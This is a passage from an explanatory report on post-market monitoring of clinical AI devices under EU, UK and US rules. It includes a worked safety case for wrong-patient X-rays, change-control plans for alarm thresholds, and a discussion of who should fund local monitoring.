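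The AI Act and the MDR overlap, but manufacturers do not have to do everything twice. They can include the monitoring plan required by the AI Act in the one they already have under the MDR. For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because the MDR covers injuries.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, delayed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's July article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, 2 August 2028.

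In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of regulated products. Most of the high-risk duties would then no longer apply to them directly, but the Commission could introduce similar requirements through the device rules. Unless Parliament and the Council adopt this change, manufacturers should prepare for the duties in the table. Most of this preparation would be useful either way, because the MDR already requires risk management and surveillance.

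### Great Britain

New post-market surveillance regulations for medical devices took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. The new regulations require a surveillance plan, regular reports and trend analysis, and shortened the usual deadline for reporting serious incidents to 15 days. A runtime monitor can therefore supply much the same evidence in Great Britain as in the EU.

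Further reforms are likely to depend more on evidence from real-world use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use in 2026. He expects conditional authorisation and new monitoring duties for companies, but warns that patients will benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone funds it.

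### Duties of hospitals

If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, a US hospital must report the death to both FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. These rules do not require the hospital to look for drift or check whether a model's scores are still accurate.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It goes further, recommending local oversight, continuing quality monitoring, checks for bias and confidential reporting of safety events. For the invented hospital, this would mean naming the people responsible for each alarm, reviewing the monitors regularly and sharing what staff learn from failures.

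In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems, including hospitals, to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and tell the provider about risks. They will also have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. FAMOS kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, which would be too short.

England has two mandatory clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers organisations that deploy the software. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety officer and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A hospital therefore cannot rely entirely on the manufacturer's safety case and must also consider its own staff, equipment and working practices.

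### A safety case for the wrong X-ray

A safety case should let a reviewer trace each hazard from the harm it could cause to the evidence that the safeguards work. The table traces one such hazard, an X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name. It uses the earlier hazard analysis, but the claim and the test result are invented.

| Part of the argument | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Wrong X-rays will cause fewer than 0.5 deaths a year across 300 hospitals |
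| Hazard analysis | With wristband barcodes but no monitor, about 1.3 deaths a year |
| Monitor | Compares each new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones |
| Threshold | A false-alarm rate of 0.6%, set with X-rays from 999 reference patients |
| Test result | The monitor caught 258 of 300 wrong X-rays (86%) |
| Fallback | The system withholds the score, a nurse checks the patient's identity within 10 minutes, and staff use NEWS2 |
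| Surveillance record | Each quarter, the team counts the mix-ups corrected in the radiology archive and how many of them the monitor flagged |

If the monitor catches 86% of wrong X-rays and staff correct every one it catches, about 0.2 deaths a year remain, well within the claim. A reviewer should then look for assumptions that the evidence does not support.

Suppose all 300 test cases came from patients with an earlier X-ray, but a fifth of the ward's patients have none. The monitor has nothing to compare for these patients, so its overall catch rate is 0.8 × 86%, or 69%. Expected deaths double to 0.4 a year, and the claim only just holds. If staff also correct only four in five flagged X-rays, the effective rate falls to 55% and about 0.6 deaths a year remain. The claim is then false, although the monitor performs as it did in the test.

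The safety case therefore also needs evidence about the nurse's response, which silent mode cannot provide. The hospital could run a drill before release and record response times during the first months of use. It could also ask a radiographer to confirm the identity of every patient who has no earlier X-ray, which would cover the gap in the monitor.

A single hospital's surveillance record is also too small to estimate the monitor's catch rate precisely. With barcodes in place, one hospital should find only about seven mix-ups a year. If the monitor flags five of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 29% to 96%. The 300 hospitals together should find about 2,200, enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points, provided they count mix-ups in the same way.

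### When changing a threshold changes the device

Suppose nurses complain about false alarms, and the manufacturer considers lowering the X-ray check's false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.2%. In a new test, this change reduces the catch rate from 86% to 70%. If staff correct every flagged X-ray but a fifth of patients still have no earlier X-ray, expected deaths rise from 0.4 to about 0.6 a year. The device would no longer meet its safety claim, even though the primary model is unchanged.

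In the United States, the manufacturer of a class II device normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 510(k) is a submission showing that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. This threshold change would probably require one. A change to the colour of the alarm message might not, unless it made the message easier to miss. The manufacturer has to document its reasoning in both cases.

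A predetermined change control plan avoids a new submission for each expected change. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they might create. FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The National Law Review reports that FDA issued its final guidance on such plans on 18 August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024. For the X-ray check, a plan might read:

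- **Permitted change:** a false-alarm rate between 0.5% and 1%.
- **Test:** the monitor must catch at least 252 of 300 wrong X-rays from patients not used in earlier tests.
- **Limit on workload:** no more than one false alarm a day for every 100 X-rays.
- **If a test fails:** the old threshold stays in place.

The proposed rate of 0.2% is outside this range, so the plan would not cover it.

Replacing the reference set can also change the device. Even if the false-alarm rate stays at 0.6%, the OOD score that triggers an alarm may go up or down, and sensitivity may change with it. If the manufacturer expects to replace the reference set every year, the plan should include the replacement and a test for it.

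FDA has also included a change plan in the definition of a device type, so such plans can be part of a binding classification as well as a topic of guidance. A final order of June 2026 put machine-learning software that makes measurements from radiological images, with such a plan, into class II with special controls (FDA, 2026). The order does not cover deterioration scores.

A hospital can adjust a monitor within the limits set by the instructions for use. If these allow a review limit between 10% and 20%, a ward that moves from 15% to 12% is using the device as intended, though it should record the reason and check the extra workload. Disabling a monitor or setting a threshold outside the permitted range may count as modifying the device. Under Article 16 of the MDR, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act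 excludes changes planned in the original assessment from its definition of a substantial modification, so it helps to decide early which thresholds may change.

### How far practice falls short

In a review cited by Dolin and colleagues, only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a surveillance plan, so probably few users can find out how a manufacturer intends to monitor its product. More plans may exist, because manufacturers do not have to publish all their internal documents. But hospitals cannot assess plans they have not seen, and manufacturers may not carry out the plans they have.

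Evidence of benefit to patients is even rarer. Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

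Two factors may lower the count, but neither fully explains a figure as low as three. The search can miss studies that do not use the product's name, and some products, such as software that sharpens images, have little direct connection with mortality and would not need a trial that measures it. A score that prompts a doctor to visit a patient is meant to change what happens to patients, so a hospital should expect evidence that it does.

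FDA clearance to sell a device does not necessarily require proof of better clinical outcomes, according to a 2025 JAMA summit report quoted in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a study of roughly 1,000 AI devices in which most of the recalled products from public companies had had no clinical testing, and many recalls came within a year of clearance. These findings are a reason for concern, but they do not show that the lack of testing led to the recalls. Showing that would require comparing the recalled devices with similar ones that stayed on the market.

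FDA has started to look for better ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, and it invited comments until 1 December 2025. On 18 November 2026 ECRI's Marcus Schabacker announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part and wants to measure performance over time where clinicians use the devices. ECRI has also extended its device-problem reporting network to cover AI and has begun to receive reports.

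The details of the contract come from Schabacker's remarks. He gave no timetable, value or list of hospitals, so the project is not yet evidence that national monitoring works. But it could fill a gap, since incident reports include only the failures that somebody notices. Regular measurements could find a model that has slowly become less accurate without causing an obvious incident.

### Who should monitor locally, and who should pay

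The argument for making manufacturers responsible for monitoring is that they sell the device, understand its internal values and can combine data from many customers. They already have legal surveillance duties. If 300 hospitals each had to build their own monitors, they would repeat much of the same work, and those with the fewest staff would probably do it worst.

Manufacturers, however, rarely have all the outcomes, and they may not know that a hospital has closed a unit or changed its treatment rules. They also have a financial interest in favourable results. Combining data from many hospitals can hide a failure at one of them. If the detection rate falls by ten percentage points at one of 300 equally large hospitals, the overall rate falls by only about 0.03 points.

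Hospitals can see local changes, but small ones have too few cases to measure performance quickly. At the same rate of deterioration, the detection-rate test that takes eight months with 400 monitored patients would take more than six years with 40. Small hospitals therefore could not usefully fulfil a duty to run this test.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to FDA's generative AI paper, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access to useful tools or discourage investment. The Chamber, whose members include manufacturers and health systems, also wants the rules to be practical for the providers who have to apply them. A monitoring requirement without funding would be impractical for many hospitals.

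Models that hospitals build themselves need a different arrangement because there may be no outside manufacturer to pay. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for models developed and used in academic medical centres. He argues that Congress should have these models regulated, but not as commercial devices. Under any such framework, the centre would still need someone other than the model's developers to check the results.

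For purchased systems, the most workable arrangement is that the manufacturer pays for the monitoring software and the staff time it requires, while the hospital supplies outcome data and reports local changes. An independent organisation could combine results from similar small hospitals and publish them in a common format. Manufacturers would probably raise prices to recover some of the cost, but hospitals could then see the cost of monitoring before buying a system. The contract should state who pays for each task, how long each party keeps the data and who investigates an alarm that neither side can explain.
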